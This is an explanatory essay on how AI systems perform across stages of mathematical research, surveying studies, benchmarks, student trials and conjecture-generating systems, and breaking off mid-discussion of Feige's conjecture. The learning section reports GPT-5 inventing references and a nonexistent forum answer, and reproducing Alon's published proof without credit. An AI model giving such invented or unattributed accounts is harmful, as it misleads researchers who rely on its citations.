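# How well AI systems handle each stage of mathematical research

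## The five kinds of work in mathematical research

Mathematical research means discovering facts about numbers, shapes, equations and other abstract objects, and proving them through a chain of logical steps from accepted assumptions. Until recently, people did nearly all of it and used computers mainly to calculate. In 2026, large language models (LLMs) began to do it too. These are AI systems trained on vast amounts of text that produce text, including mathematics, in reply to a prompt. In October, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), from MIT's mathematics department, wrote in *Mathematics of the Future* that LLMs could produce a decent result, sometimes an excellent one, within an hour and with little or no help from a mathematician. In December, Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, listed among AI's recent results a proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, a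 famous conjecture with consequences for prime numbers.

Proving things is only part of the work, and a common judgement in 2026 was that AI did this part well and much of the rest less well. Daniel Litt, who works on algebraic geometry and number theory at the University of Toronto, wrote in his essay *A beginning for mathematics* (13 September 2026) that AI systems "arguably underperform us at theory-building, asking questions, exposition", although by then they were "autonomously resolving major open questions". He was warning against building a profession on these weaknesses, since he expected models to improve faster than universities could adapt. He named no model and cited no test, so his remark is one mathematician's impression at one date and needs checking against evidence.

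Mathematical research can be sorted into five kinds of work. Learning what is known means finding earlier results and understanding them well enough to use them. Asking means choosing what to work on and stating it precisely. Answering means settling a question that somebody has already stated. Theory-building means creating definitions, objects and general results that organise a subject and let people ask questions they could not ask before. Exposition means writing meant to help readers understand a piece of mathematics, not just assure them that it is correct.

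### From equations to groups

The idea of a group, now basic to algebra, grew out of all five kinds of work. The quadratic formula gives the solutions, or roots, of any quadratic equation using arithmetic and a square root. In the sixteenth century, Italian mathematicians found similar but longer formulas for equations of degree three and four. Around 1770, Joseph-Louis Lagrange studied these formulas and noticed that they all work for the same reason. Each depends on expressions in the roots that take only a few different values when one shuffles the roots. With four roots, for instance, x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ takes just three values under all 24 shuffles, so one can find those values by solving an equation of degree three, which mathematicians already knew how to do. Lagrange's study of the formulas was an example of learning, and it changed the questions mathematicians asked next.

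They asked whether degree five has a formula too. The question is well-posed, meaning that it is stated precisely and any answer is either right or wrong. Niels Henrik Abel proved in 1824 that no such formula exists. A precise statement that mathematicians believe or propose but have not proved is a conjecture, and once somebody proves it, it is a theorem. Abel's proof used a smaller result of Augustin-Louis Cauchy's, that an expression in five letters takes one, two or at least five values when one shuffles the letters. Mathematicians call a smaller result used to prove a larger one a lemma. A counterexample is an object that shows a general claim to be false. The equation x⁵ − x − 1 = 0 is a counterexample to the claim that the solutions of every degree-five equation can be written using only arithmetic and roots.

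Abel's theorem left open which equations can be solved by arithmetic and roots, since some equations of degree five, such as x⁵ = 2, are easy to solve that way. Évariste Galois answered this question around 1830 by inventing an object. He attached to each equation the shuffles of its roots that preserve every algebraic relation among them. For example, the equation (x² − 2)(x² − 3) = 0 has roots √2, −√2, √3 and −√3. Swapping √2 with −√2 is allowed, as is swapping √3 with −√3, but swapping √2 with √3 is not, because their squares are 2 and 3. Four of the 24 possible shuffles are allowed, and carrying out any two of them in succession gives one of the four. Galois called such a collection a group, and showed that an equation is solvable by arithmetic and roots exactly when its group breaks down, step by step, into pieces of the simplest kind.

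Almost nobody could follow Galois's work at first. The Paris Academy's referee found the memoir too unclear to judge, Galois died in 1832, and Joseph Liouville published the work only in 1846. Camille Jordan's treatise of 1870 gave other mathematicians a systematic account. By then mathematicians were asking questions about groups themselves, such as which finite groups do not break down any further, and that question occupied them for much of the twentieth century.

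The five kinds of work overlap and do not come in a fixed order. *What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026) states that research "has never been a purely linear process". Lauren Williams of Harvard said in a New York Times interview, quoted at length in New Savanna's *Three mathematicians are not impressed with the ability of AI* (2026), that developing a framework for a big question involves dividing it into smaller, more tractable ones. Her colleague Mohammed Abouzaid added that mathematicians tend to value a solved problem by the questions it opens, so a conjecture can be resolved in a disappointing way that leaves nothing to investigate. Any system that proves a long theorem has therefore formulated many small questions along the way, and perhaps a definition or two. Litt's judgement is about the larger questions and theories that other people go on using after the proof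 is finished.

### Other ways to divide the work

Williams and Abouzaid belong to a group of eleven mathematicians who gave AI systems ten questions from their own unpublished research. Their paper, *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026), names three components of research: creating and selecting questions, developing theories for approaching them, and finding and proving answers. It uses the example of the Poincaré conjecture, a statement about three-dimensional shapes. Grigori Perelman proved the conjecture, but only after William Thurston had developed a new way of thinking about geometric objects and Richard Hamilton had invented a kind of dynamics that describes how such objects change. The experiment tested only the third component, which the group calls the most well-specified and measurable.

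Terence Tao of UCLA divides the work by the stages a proof goes through. In a May 2026 talk, according to Panidapu's *A New Consciousness of Mathematics*, he distinguished generating a proof, verifying it and digesting it, which means slowly turning a correct argument into something people understand and can build on. In August, *Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026) expanded the sequence to solution, verification, clear communication, acceptance by other mathematicians and finally inclusion in textbooks, where a result gets "its right proof rather than its first proof". Jordan did something like this for Galois's work. Tao deliberately leaves out theory-building, which he considers at least as significant and in need of its own analysis.

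*From Formulation to Articulation* (Tian and Narayanan, 2026) uses four stages (formulation, solution, verification and articulation) and applies them to recent AI-assisted results in information theory, the mathematics of communication and data compression. People formulated the question in all 24 entries in its table. This suggests that machines may be poor at formulating questions, but the cases are illustrative, they come from one field, and many concern conjectures that people had already published. Such a sample would contain few machine-made questions even if machines were good at making them.

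| Kind of work | Abouzaid and colleagues | Tao | Tian and Narayanan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | no separate entry | no separate entry | no separate entry |
| Asking | creating and selecting questions | starting point of the chain | formulation |
| Answering | finding and proving answers | solution, verification | solution, verification |
| Theory-building | developing theories | a separate activity; final stage overlaps with it | no separate entry |
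| Exposition | no separate entry | communication; later stages depend on it | articulation |

None of the three treats learning as a separate kind of work, presumably because human researchers take it for granted. Panidapu, writing as a student, does include "Read a lot" among the steps. Separating learning is useful for AI because a system that answers an open question may have worked out the answer or found it in an old paper, and Abouzaid and colleagues remark that the two abilities are hard to tell apart in a test. Exposition should also be separate because a machine can now produce a correct proof that nobody, including the person who asked for it, can explain.

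### What can be measured

Of the five kinds of work, answering is the easiest to check. Calculation can often confirm a counterexample. A computer can check every step of a formal proof, which is a proof written in a language such as Lean, down to the axioms. Using AI to translate ordinary mathematics into such a language is called autoformalisation. Tian and Narayanan point out that a person or another system must still make sure that the formal statement matches the theorem in the paper. Proofs in ordinary prose need expert graders, who have to interpret the question as well as check the answer. In *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind had people grade 200 AI answers to problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős had left open. The graders found 63 answers correct under some reading of the question, but only 13 correct under the reading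 they took to be the intended one.

Learning is also partly checkable, since a reader can look up whether a cited paper exists and contains the result. In an example from the same team, a system with web search cited a real 1976 paper for a "classical result" that does not appear in it. A reader who only glanced at the bibliography would miss this error.

There is no reference answer to check a question against. Braverman argues that a theorem's significance is the value people assign to it, that no "hard" technical signal fixes that value, and that a machine therefore cannot decide what matters to us. Even if he is right, we could gather evidence on how well a machine asks questions by observing whether experts find its questions worth pursuing, or whether anybody takes them up. But the experts will differ, the samples will be small, and the interesting part of the result may take years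 to arrive.

Theories take longer still. Some forty years passed between Galois's memoir and Jordan's treatise, and no theory that an AI system proposed in 2026 can have gone through a comparable period. Tao calls exposition a "fuzzier" target than verification. Referees can grade a text for clarity, and one could test whether readers can explain the argument afterwards, though this takes far more work than checking a proof in Lean.

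Mathematicians valued proving theorems above other kinds of work well before AI arrived. Bessis, in *The fall of the theorem economy*, describes a culture in which definitions earn no credit, exposition counts against its author and the best jobs go to whoever proved the hardest theorems, though he exaggerates somewhat, which he denies. Litt likewise says that mathematicians have pursued their goals mainly by proving theorems. The philosopher and mathematician Kasirzadeh, in *A New Dawn For Mathematical Progress* (2026), calls the corresponding idea of progress the checklist model, because it counts solved problems from a list. She contrasts it with a model in which mathematics is open-ended and what counts as progress depends on human purposes. Benchmarks for AI have mostly followed the checklist model. The evidence about answering questions therefore consists of graded tests and checked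 proofs, while the evidence about asking them, building theories and exposition is largely expert testimony, which is useful but thinner. This imbalance may distort comparisons between the kinds of work.

### Help, guidance and autonomy

"AI" in these discussions can mean quite different systems. A reasoning model is an LLM trained to work through a problem at length before answering. A scaffold is software around a model that makes it try repeatedly, criticise its own drafts, use tools or work with copies of itself. Aletheia, the DeepMind system behind the Erdős answers, is a reasoning model in a scaffold where one copy writes a solution, another looks for errors and a third revises. The cycle repeats until the checking copy approves the solution or the attempts run out. On the 13 Erdős problems that Aletheia got right, the DeepMind team also ran a system with the same underlying model but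 without this scaffold. It solved eight of them and used about twice as much computation. A model's failure without a scaffold is therefore weak evidence about what it can do with a good one.

What the person contributed matters just as much. A system may help by finding references, running calculations or filling in routine steps while the person supplies the core mathematics. It may work under guidance, where both contribute something essential and the person typically picks directions and catches errors. Or it may work autonomously, with nobody supplying mathematical ideas or isolating the core of the problem. Feng and colleagues use a similar scale, running from "primarily human" through collaboration to "essentially autonomous", and their own results illustrate it, though they are modest by the standards of late 2026.

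In the team's autonomous case, people asked Aletheia to compute certain constants in arithmetic geometry for three families of groups, and it returned a fully correct solution for each family from a single query. In a collaborative case, on systems of interacting particles, Aletheia outlined a proof with several key lemmas, and two mathematicians worked out the details and found simpler arguments. The line between collaboration and mere help is less clear. For a paper on decision-making under uncertainty, Aletheia found a sharper bound than any of the mathematicians who had tried. The team still classes the paper as primarily human, on the grounds that the AI's part was minor and the authors could have supplied it themselves, though one could dispute that.

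The standards apply to each kind of work separately. The constants in arithmetic geometry are an autonomous answer, but people posed the question and wrote the paper. In an example of asking under guidance, a mathematician asked a Gemini model for a "meaningful, interesting generalization" of a result. The model proposed one with heuristic reasons, and the people involved generalised it further and proved it. Tian and Narayanan set a stricter condition for autonomous asking. Given no more than a broad field, the system must identify the question and explain why it is new and significant before anyone selects it for further work.

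Even a clear case of autonomy does not show the system's base rate, which is the share of all attempted problems that it solves. Etingof and Gerovitch caution that successes do not show how many other attempts failed, or how much computing and human guidance the successes required. Feng and colleagues reported in February 2026 that three of their papers grew out of a wider trial on research-level problems, and that the AI made no autonomous progress on most of those problems.

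## Learning what is already known

Learning what is already known involves both an AI system's own command of existing results and its ability to help people understand them. A system can have a strong command of mathematics and still teach it poorly. By late 2025, leading models already had an impressive command of the literature. Whether they help people learn depends much more on who is learning and what that person asks the model to do.

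In autumn 2025 Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, wanted to know whether a set of functions was compact, meaning roughly that every sequence in the set has a subsequence converging to something in the set. GPT-5 gave him a proof in 22 seconds. The proof used the Kolmogorov–Riesz lemma, which he had never heard of, so he looked it up and found that it exists. He estimated that GPT-5 had saved him between one and three hours. His account appears in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), a collection of case studies written partly by OpenAI staff, so the collection is likely to favour successes.

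In the same collection, Nikita Zhivotovskiy describes giving GPT-5 a geometric theorem that he and four co-authors had proved but not yet made public. They had shown that every convex, compact set of points with non-negative coordinates contains a small subset such that, for each point of the set, some point of the subset is at least 1/32 as large in every coordinate. GPT-5 connected this with a 2000 paper by Papadimitriou and Yannakakis on choosing among options judged by several criteria at once. The mathematicians confirmed the link, which had looked invented, when they worked through the older proof and saw that it dealt with the same kind of covering. They then extended their own theorem in that direction.

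### Searching by meaning

Keyword search looks for the words in the query, so it can miss a relevant paper that uses different ones. Semantic search tries to match meanings. Typically, a program converts the query and every text in the collection into lists of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and returns the texts whose lists are closest to the query's. An LLM with web access can do something similar by rephrasing a question in different terminology and reading the search results.

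In the summer of 2025, work by Aaron Pixton, an algebraic geometer at the University of Michigan, suggested that every finite connected graph should come with a natural vector space of polynomials, with variables corresponding to the vertices, whose dimension equals the graph's number of spanning trees (sets of edges that connect all the vertices without forming a loop). A triangle has three spanning trees, since deleting any one edge leaves one, so its space should have dimension three. Pixton needed to find out what was already known about such spaces. Words like "graph", "polynomial" and "spanning tree" occur together in a great many irrelevant papers, and some of the relevant literature uses the name "parking functions", which nobody starting from his description would think to search for. Pixton (2025) recounts in *Large Language Models in Math* that an LLM suggested a few papers, which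 included exactly what he wanted. He still had to read them himself, because the models' summaries of papers very often got details wrong.

Chatbots did less well in a controlled test. For *Semantic Search over 9 Million Mathematical Theorems*, Alexander, Leonen and colleagues (2026) had three research mathematicians describe 111 results from memory, then checked whether various tools listed the right one among their first 20 answers. ChatGPT 5.2 with web search did so for 19.8% of the queries, Gemini 3 Pro for 27.0%, and a semantic search engine built by the team for 45.0%. The engine also found the right paper for 56.8% of the queries, compared with 37.8% for Google and 2.7% for the search function of arXiv, where mathematicians post preprints. It works from a short plain-English "slogan" that an LLM writes for each theorem. With one small model doing the matching, using slogans instead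 of the theorems' original notation raised the success rate from 9.0% to 25.2%, so notation was a large part of the difficulty. The team seems to have tuned its engine on these same queries, which would inflate its scores. It also marked a chatbot wrong if it found the theorem but gave the wrong theorem number.

A model that can find published theorems may still fail to find one that a particular proof needs. *Re²Math* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cut off published proofs just before a step that relies on someone else's result and asked models to find a published theorem that would justify the step. Any suitable theorem counted, not only the one originally cited. On 200 such gaps, spread evenly over five areas of mathematics, the best model succeeded 7.0% of the time. Models much more often returned a real published statement that did not justify the step. They could search only a fixed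 collection through a shared interface, without browsing or opening files, so 7% probably understates what a model with ordinary tools could do. Part of the trouble is that a theorem taken out of its paper loses the definitions it depends on. *Matlas* (Ju, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a search engine covering 8.07 million statements from about 435,000 papers and 1,900 textbooks, tries to fix this by writing the missing definitions back into each statement.

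Both tests are older than the leading models of late 2026, and their tasks are harder than Pixton's. He wanted a few papers worth reading and could judge for himself whether they fitted.

### Solved problems marked as open

Literature search had its most public successes on the problems of Paul Erdős. The mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps an online database of these problems, and his label "open" means only that he does not know of a paper that solves the problem. In October 2025 Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke gave GPT-5 each open problem and told it to search for a solution despite the label. According to their chapter in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*, the model found published solutions to ten problems and substantial partial results on ten more. At the end of that month the database listed 685 of its 1,105 problems as open.

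Some of these solutions would have been very hard to find by keyword search. Problem 515 asks about integrals along a path to infinity, and the paper that settles it proves a more general result about subharmonic functions without mentioning Erdős or his question. Christian Pommerenke answered Problem 1043 in a 1961 paper, in a side comment between two theorems. Even the published review of the paper overlooked the comment. For Problem 750, GPT-5 found a result about a slightly different question and supplied the short argument that connects the two.

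In OpenAI's first announcement, Kevin Weil, then a vice president at the company, wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Mathematicians Puzzled Over a Famous Problem for 80 Years*. The problems had already been solved. Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, made the same mistake on Christmas morning, when he posted what he believed was the first autonomous LLM solution to an Erdős problem, number 333. Within hours another user pointed out that Erdős himself had resolved it in a 1977 paper, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*.

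Google DeepMind's Aletheia had by then identified the old solution to problem 333, during its run on 700 open problems from 2 to 9 December 2025. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) break down the 13 answers that addressed the intended question. Aletheia found five in the literature and worked out three that people later discovered in print. The other five seemed new, down from nine before the team searched thoroughly, and the team warns that the number may fall again. Quanta Magazine later reported four as new and nine as old. The team spent more time checking the literature and the intended meaning of the problems than on anything else, including checking the proofs. One answer turned up as an offhand remark in a 1981 paper whose authors seemed unaware that they had settled an Erdős problem.

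Scientific American reported that from October 2025 onwards, AI tools helped mark about 100 Erdős problems as solved, mostly through literature search. This is useful, but many of the problems were obscure rather than difficult, and the right expert might have settled them quickly. Bloom and Terence Tao also began posting failed searches on the site, since a problem is more likely to be open if several models cannot find a solution in the literature.

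A model may also reproduce a known result without identifying its source. Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan asked GPT-5 about a problem on error-correcting codes that had interested them for years. After several wrong arguments, it produced an elegant proof of a lower bound, and the two were delighted until they learned that Noga Alon had published the same proof. GPT-5 had not mentioned Alon, though a new query to GPT-5 Pro later found his paper. Feng and colleagues call this danger "subconscious plagiarism", and a formal proof does not reveal it.

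The evidence on invented references is anecdotal. Sawhney and Sellke saw none in their searches. Gowers found them rare with GPT-5, though in one conversation GPT-5 Pro cited a paper he could not find and, when he complained, cited a highly relevant one but named the wrong authors. GPT-5 told Guruswami and Gopalan that one of them had already asked their question on an online forum and received an answer, but neither the post nor the answer existed. A count of invented references from newer models would be more useful than these anecdotes.

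### Explaining and checking

In August 2025 Pixton said LLMs were good at searching the literature, writing code and formatting documents for him. He found them unhelpful for proofs, for reading papers and for teaching him mathematics directly. He thought they were extremely well-read but "ill-suited as teachers". On subjects he knew well, a model usually handled his first question, but after one or two follow-ups it began to mix up definitions and confidently state falsehoods.

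Pixton (2026) published a new assessment a year later under the same title, *Large Language Models in Math*. He now used LLMs fairly often, and thought 2026 was the year some of his exchanges with them began to improve his understanding on balance, though only slightly. He distinguishes three roles for LLMs. An explainer explains someone else's mathematical writing, such as a paper, to him. A sanity checker reads a few paragraphs of his own writing and looks for a simple mistake, an easy counterexample or a standard proof. A problem solver tries to answer a question that he expects to be hard.

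He thinks models are poor explainers. Their explanations either include too many unimportant details, without showing which ones matter, or are so short that they are wrong or meaningless. He calls reading AI summaries of papers "one of the most dangerous things you can do", because a summary may omit a condition the theorem needs to be true, and he would rather skim the introduction. A model can still clear up a particular confusion after he has read the paper, but he regards that as closer to sanity checking.

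He rates AI models as good sanity checkers. One of his questions this year was whether a convex polytope (a solid with flat faces, in any dimension) can always be cut into simplices, the higher-dimensional relatives of triangles, without adding new corners. He strongly suspected that a standard argument existed but had forgotten it. A useful reply to such a question is short, and he can see at a glance whether it contains a helpful observation. He must write out a self-contained version of the question and may wait up to three hours for a serious answer, though writing it out often clears up the matter before he asks. If the model instead returns a long argument from deep results, he has to check that argument and may decide that it isn't worth the effort. Models have been of little direct use to him as problem solvers, partly because many of his problems are open-ended.

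The pattern fits a principle from his 2025 document that LLMs help most where their output is easy to verify. Counterexamples meet that condition, but people who need an explanation of an unfamiliar subject will find it hard to check.

Some mathematicians have more success learning from models. Najib Idrissi of Université Paris Cité uses them to explain unfamiliar mathematics and find references, and reports in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)* (2026) that they have been helpful. He and Pixton may disagree less than this suggests, since Idrissi is also unimpressed by how models write mathematics. He asks two or three other models to find errors in a promising argument, then reads it critically himself. He doesn't treat their agreement as confirmation, because different models make related mistakes.

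Sawhney and Sellke had GPT-5 translate and explain an old German paper by Pommerenke that contained most of the work on Problem 1043, and could then verify the proof themselves. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* describes how Ernest Ryu of UCLA used models to fill gaps in his lecture notes. The models sometimes found errors in his reasoning or a simpler proof. All three mathematicians had a specific text or argument to work from and enough training to check the replies. Wouter van Doorn, who almost completed a master's degree in mathematics and works in customer service, is a partial exception. He takes ideas from LLMs, tries to understand them, then simplifies and generalises them. Tolerance for error also matters. Johannes Schmitt of ETH Zurich thinks some colleagues give up on models because so much of their output is wrong, while he is content to ignore the bad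 ideas and keep the good ones.

### Experiments on students

Evidence beyond such testimony comes from students, whose situation differs from a researcher's. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) summarises a trial by Bastani and colleagues in which roughly 1,000 high-school students practised mathematics with or without unrestricted access to GPT-4. Those with access did 48% better during practice but 17% worse on the exam, which everyone took unaided. The paper's own study uses millions of interactions with a commercial mathematics platform over eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, and finds that students spent less time on problems and learned less from them. It had no random assignment, so it is weaker evidence than the trial that AI was the cause, but it covers ordinary study over a much longer time. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026),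 354 people worked on fraction problems, some with an AI that would give the answer on request. Once they had to work alone, those who had used the AI performed worse and gave up sooner.

The study closest to research mathematics took place in an undergraduate course on proofs. In *Chat-Based Support Alone May Not Be Enough*, Chen, Judicke and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 155 students to receive an AI tutor after either the first or the second midterm exam. The tutor included a GPT-4o chatbot, instructed to give hints rather than answers, and a tool that commented on students' draft proofs. Early access raised homework scores by about 2.7 points, but exam scores did not differ detectably between the groups. Students who used the chatbot more did worse on the third exam, even after controlling for earlier results, while those who used the proof-review tool more did not. Chen and colleagues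 caution that this may be because struggling students asked the chatbot for more help.

Other experiments have found gains. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by Google and the education company Eedi, 165 pupils at five British schools received chat-based help in mathematics. Those supported by LearnLM, a model trained for teaching, solved 66.2% of new problems on later topics, compared with 60.7% for pupils with human tutors alone. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) pooled 14 experiments in various subjects and found an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.29). This gain is modest but worthwhile, since the median educational intervention achieves about 0.10.

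Their own trial suggests why the results vary. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study a technical topic (not mathematics) and write an essay, with or without AI. Students with access to AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on an immediate test and 3.9 points higher a week later, working without AI both times. Those who had used the AI to explain things kept most of their advantage, while those who had it write the essay did not. This comparison is rough because only 9% of AI users used it solely to write the essay, and students chose how to use it. Experiments that assigned students a way of using AI mostly found the same pattern. In the trial by Bastani and colleagues, for example, students who used a version of GPT-4 that gave teacher-designed hints later scored 0.18 standard deviations higher than those who used the unrestricted version.

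This partly reconciles Pixton with Idrissi. A mathematician who works through an argument and asks AI about the step that puzzles him is using it much as the successful students did, while one who reads a summary instead of the paper lets AI do the part of the work he would have learned from. But doing better on a test a week later is far short of mastering a research field, and several of these trials used GPT-4 or GPT-4o, which were old by late 2026.

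### Fewer questions on MathOverflow

MathOverflow is a website where mathematicians publicly ask and answer research-level questions. *The End of Mathematics* (Litt, August 2026) presents a graph of its monthly activity, in which both questions and answers have fallen. The decline began slowly, before AI could have had much effect, as discussion moved to Discord and other places. Litt attributes the decline since the start of 2025 largely to AI. He was most struck by the fall in answers. If AI had made people better at answering, or left them more time for it, one might expect them to work through the backlog of old questions, but he found no sign of this in the site's statistics.

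His explanation is plausible, since an LLM can often point at once to the right reference, which a MathOverflow user would have taken a day to do. Stack Overflow, the equivalent site for programmers, has declined far more. It received 17,938 questions in December 2024, 3,314 in December 2025 and 1,442 in July 2026, according to PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July*. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (2026) reports that in the three years after ChatGPT's release, basic questions on Stack Overflow fell from about 33% of the total to 6.7%, while advanced ones rose from 15% to 53.8%. The number of advanced questions may not have risen, since the total fell so much, but the shift suggests that people took their easy questions to AI first. MathOverflow never had many easy questions, so a steep fall there may mean that researchers now take fairly hard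 questions to AI as well.

Timing alone cannot establish this. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026), for example, rules out a fall of more than 3.4% in requests for help in the Reddit communities where people seek information. One would have to know which kinds of MathOverflow question disappeared, and whether the people who used to ask them now ask a model, a colleague on Discord or nobody. The counts also don't show whether mathematicians are learning less. Someone who gets a good answer in private may learn as much as before, but nobody else can read or correct that answer, or find it ten years later.

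## Asking questions and choosing problems

Whether an AI system can come up with good mathematical questions depends on what one means by asking, which can refer to several tasks that differ greatly in difficulty. The system might produce a true statement that nobody has proved, produce one that mathematicians find interesting, choose which known problem to attack, or find the lemma that makes a proof possible.

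Producing true but unproved statements is trivial, but picking out the few worthwhile ones is hard. Litt imagines a computer, programmed only with the grammar of formulas, that conjectures every mathematical proposition in alphabetical order. It will eventually conjecture both the Riemann hypothesis and its negation, one of which must be true. A quicker method is to write down a random 100-digit number and conjecture that it isn't prime. This will be true about 229 times in 230, and almost certainly nobody has considered that number before, but the answer is of no interest. Litt argues that mathematicians can't really value solving a problem just because it is open.

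### Conjectures before language models

Early systems chose questions by testing statements of a fixed form against examples. Graffiti, a program that Siemion Fajtlowicz wrote at the University of Houston in the 1980s, worked on graphs, which are networks of points and connecting lines. It calculated many numerical properties of a collection of graphs and looked for inequalities between these properties that held for every graph in the collection. To filter out uninteresting inequalities, a later version kept a new one only if it gave a sharper bound for at least one graph than every inequality already on the list. One of Graffiti's conjectures was that the average distance between points in a connected graph never exceeds the size of the largest set of points with no direct connections between them. Fan Chung proved this in 1988.

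The Ramanujan Machine, which a team at the Technion in Israel published in 2021, looked for formulas for constants such as e and π. It computed a huge number of continued fractions (fractions nested inside fractions) to a few digits, compared them with simple expressions in the constant, and checked any matches to many more digits. One of the formulas it found was

e/(e − 2) = 4 − 1/(5 − 2/(6 − 3/(7 − …))).

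Agreement to a hundred digits is very strong evidence for such a formula, though not a proof.

In the same year, researchers at DeepMind and several universities used neural networks to guide mathematicians towards conjectures that the mathematicians then wrote themselves. As Ju and Dong explain in *AI for Mathematics* (2026), the mathematicians begin by guessing that two kinds of mathematical data are related. They train a network to predict one from the other, and if it succeeds, they measure which inputs influenced its predictions most. In knot theory, a network learned to use measurements of a knot's geometry to predict a number that comes from the knot's algebraic description, and only a few of the measurements mattered. The mathematicians turned this relationship into a precise conjecture, found counterexamples to it, and proved a corrected version.

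Ju and Dong also describe an unexpected pattern. A simple classifier was surprisingly good at sorting elliptic curves, a kind of cubic equation important in number theory, by a property called rank. When researchers tried to find out why, they plotted certain averages and saw them oscillate. These oscillations, called "murmurations", have since become a research subject of their own. But the method requires a problem with plenty of data and people who understand both the mathematics and the machine learning, so automation is limited.

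### Conjectures from language models

LLMs can propose statements of any form, and the first pipelines filtered them automatically. *LeanConjecturer* (2025) generates statements in Lean and discards those that Lean can prove directly from its standard library, since they aren't new. It then runs an automatic prover on the rest and counts a statement as potentially non-trivial if the prover fails, though the statement may simply be false. *Discovering New Theorems via LLMs with In-Context Proof Learning in Lean* (2025) describes a similar loop, in which the prompt says conjectures "do not need to be true" and a second model tries to prove them. "Novel" here means only that the statement doesn't follow at once from the library or from the system's earlier output, so the conjecture about a 100-digit number would probably pass.

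*Mapping Mathematical Hardness* (2026) uses an agent, HypothesiX, to look for conjectures about patterns among the prime numbers. It acknowledges more openly than earlier work that people often still have to judge whether a new conjecture is novel and significant.

A November 2026 system, described in *Guiding AI Agents to Generate Conjectures* (Kambhamettu, Krashen and Ungar, 2026), tries to generate more interesting conjectures. It builds on the observation that new theorems often modify old ones, for example by weakening an assumption, strengthening the conclusion or moving to a new setting. The agent, which runs on Claude Opus 5.5, starts with one published paper and splits each of its main theorems into a setting, assumptions and a conclusion. It then follows the paper's references to earlier work and its citations in later work, and splits the relevant theorems there in the same way.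 Wherever one theorem builds on another, the agent records what changed and what new idea the change required. Kambhamettu and colleagues call the resulting network a Theorem Evolution Graph.

When a pattern in the network suggests a next step, the agent writes it down as a candidate conjecture and searches for it in the literature. If somebody has already proved it, the agent adds the theorem to the network and continues. If somebody has already posed it as a question, the agent drops it. The agent finally submits one conjecture. Each run costs at most $7 and takes at most an hour.

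One of the starting papers was about Wythoff Nim, a game in which two players take tokens from two piles. A player may take any number from one pile or the same number from both, and whoever takes the last token wins. The losing positions for the player about to move are (1, 2), (3, 5), (4, 7) and so on, in a pattern that depends on the golden ratio. The paper proves that if one arbitrarily relabels finitely many positions as won or lost, the losing positions far from the start still follow this pattern, shifted by a whole number.

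Two agents, one with the graph method and one without, began by asking whether the original theorem about Wythoff Nim also holds for a family of related games. Both ran simulations and found that whole-number shifts didn't work. The agent without the graph concluded that the result was special to Wythoff Nim, tested 406 alterations of that game and proposed a refinement of the theorem. The agent with the graph recorded the failure and kept reading. It found a 2009 theorem about the related games two citations away from the starting paper. The shifts in that theorem were fractions, but it covered only special alterations. The agent worked out a formula for the fractions, checked it on random examples, and conjectured that it covers every finite alteration of every game in the family, with few exceptions. This conjecture would combine both theorems into one statement.

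Kambhamettu and colleagues ran the same comparison on 30 papers. Three LLMs from different companies judged each pair of conjectures and chose the graph method's 50 times and the other 29 times, with 11 ties. A mathematician who had written 12 of the papers judged those 12 pairs blind and preferred the graph method's conjecture in eight. The LLMs rated the graph method's conjectures as more significant, ambitious and insightful but much less plausible. A referee model rejected some of the conjectures as false or already known, and nobody has proved any of them.

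The advantage is uncertain. If one counts each paper once, instead of treating the three judges' verdicts as independent, the graph method wins 63% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 47% to 79%, which includes the 50% expected if the methods were equally good. Any advantage seems to come from comparing theorems, since giving an agent the graph method's reading list instead of the other agent's made no detectable difference. The experiment also compares two AI methods, so it doesn't show how either would fare against a good mathematician. Because the agent follows citations, it will tend to extend known theorems, as Kambhamettu and colleagues acknowledge, and may miss connections between distant subjects. Most questions in ordinary papers are extensions of this kind, but Galois's question about which equations are solvable led much further.

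*PatternMiner* (2026), also from November, combines an LLM's reasoning with the older approach of learning from examples. An LLM agent trains small neural networks on data about a problem and formulates conjectures by examining what the networks have learned. It can try to prove these conjectures at any point. The system formulated and proved conjectures related to four problems. These proofs are better evidence of truth than the graph method provides, but they don't show how interesting the conjectures are. The stated motive is "conjecture scarcity", the worry that good conjectures will be in short supply once AI has made proofs plentiful.

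Reports of AI systems "conjecturing" are easy to misread because the word has several meanings. In *Conjecturing* (2025), the conjecture is the missing answer to a given problem, such as the value of a sum, which a model must guess before it can state the theorem formally. Models did very badly when asked for the answer alone, but this tested answering problems rather than posing new ones, and the models are now old.

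### Which known problem to attack

A mathematician choosing a problem from a list has to judge which are worth solving and which might be solvable. In August 2026, Litt reported that three groups had independently produced very similar proofs of Feige's 1/e conjecture at almost the same time. Two of the groups disclosed that AI had found the proof.

The conjecture concerns n independent random quantities that are never negative and average 1 each, so their total averages n. Uriel Feige conjectured that the total is less than n + 1 with probability at least 1/e, or about 37%. The 1/e comes from an extreme case in which each quantity is n + 1 with probability 1/(n + 1) and otherwise zero. The total is then below n + 1 only if every quantity is zero, and the probability of this approaches 1/e as n grows. Feige had proved the statement with 1/13 in place of 1/e, so the problem was precise and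 well known, with an obvious gap to close.

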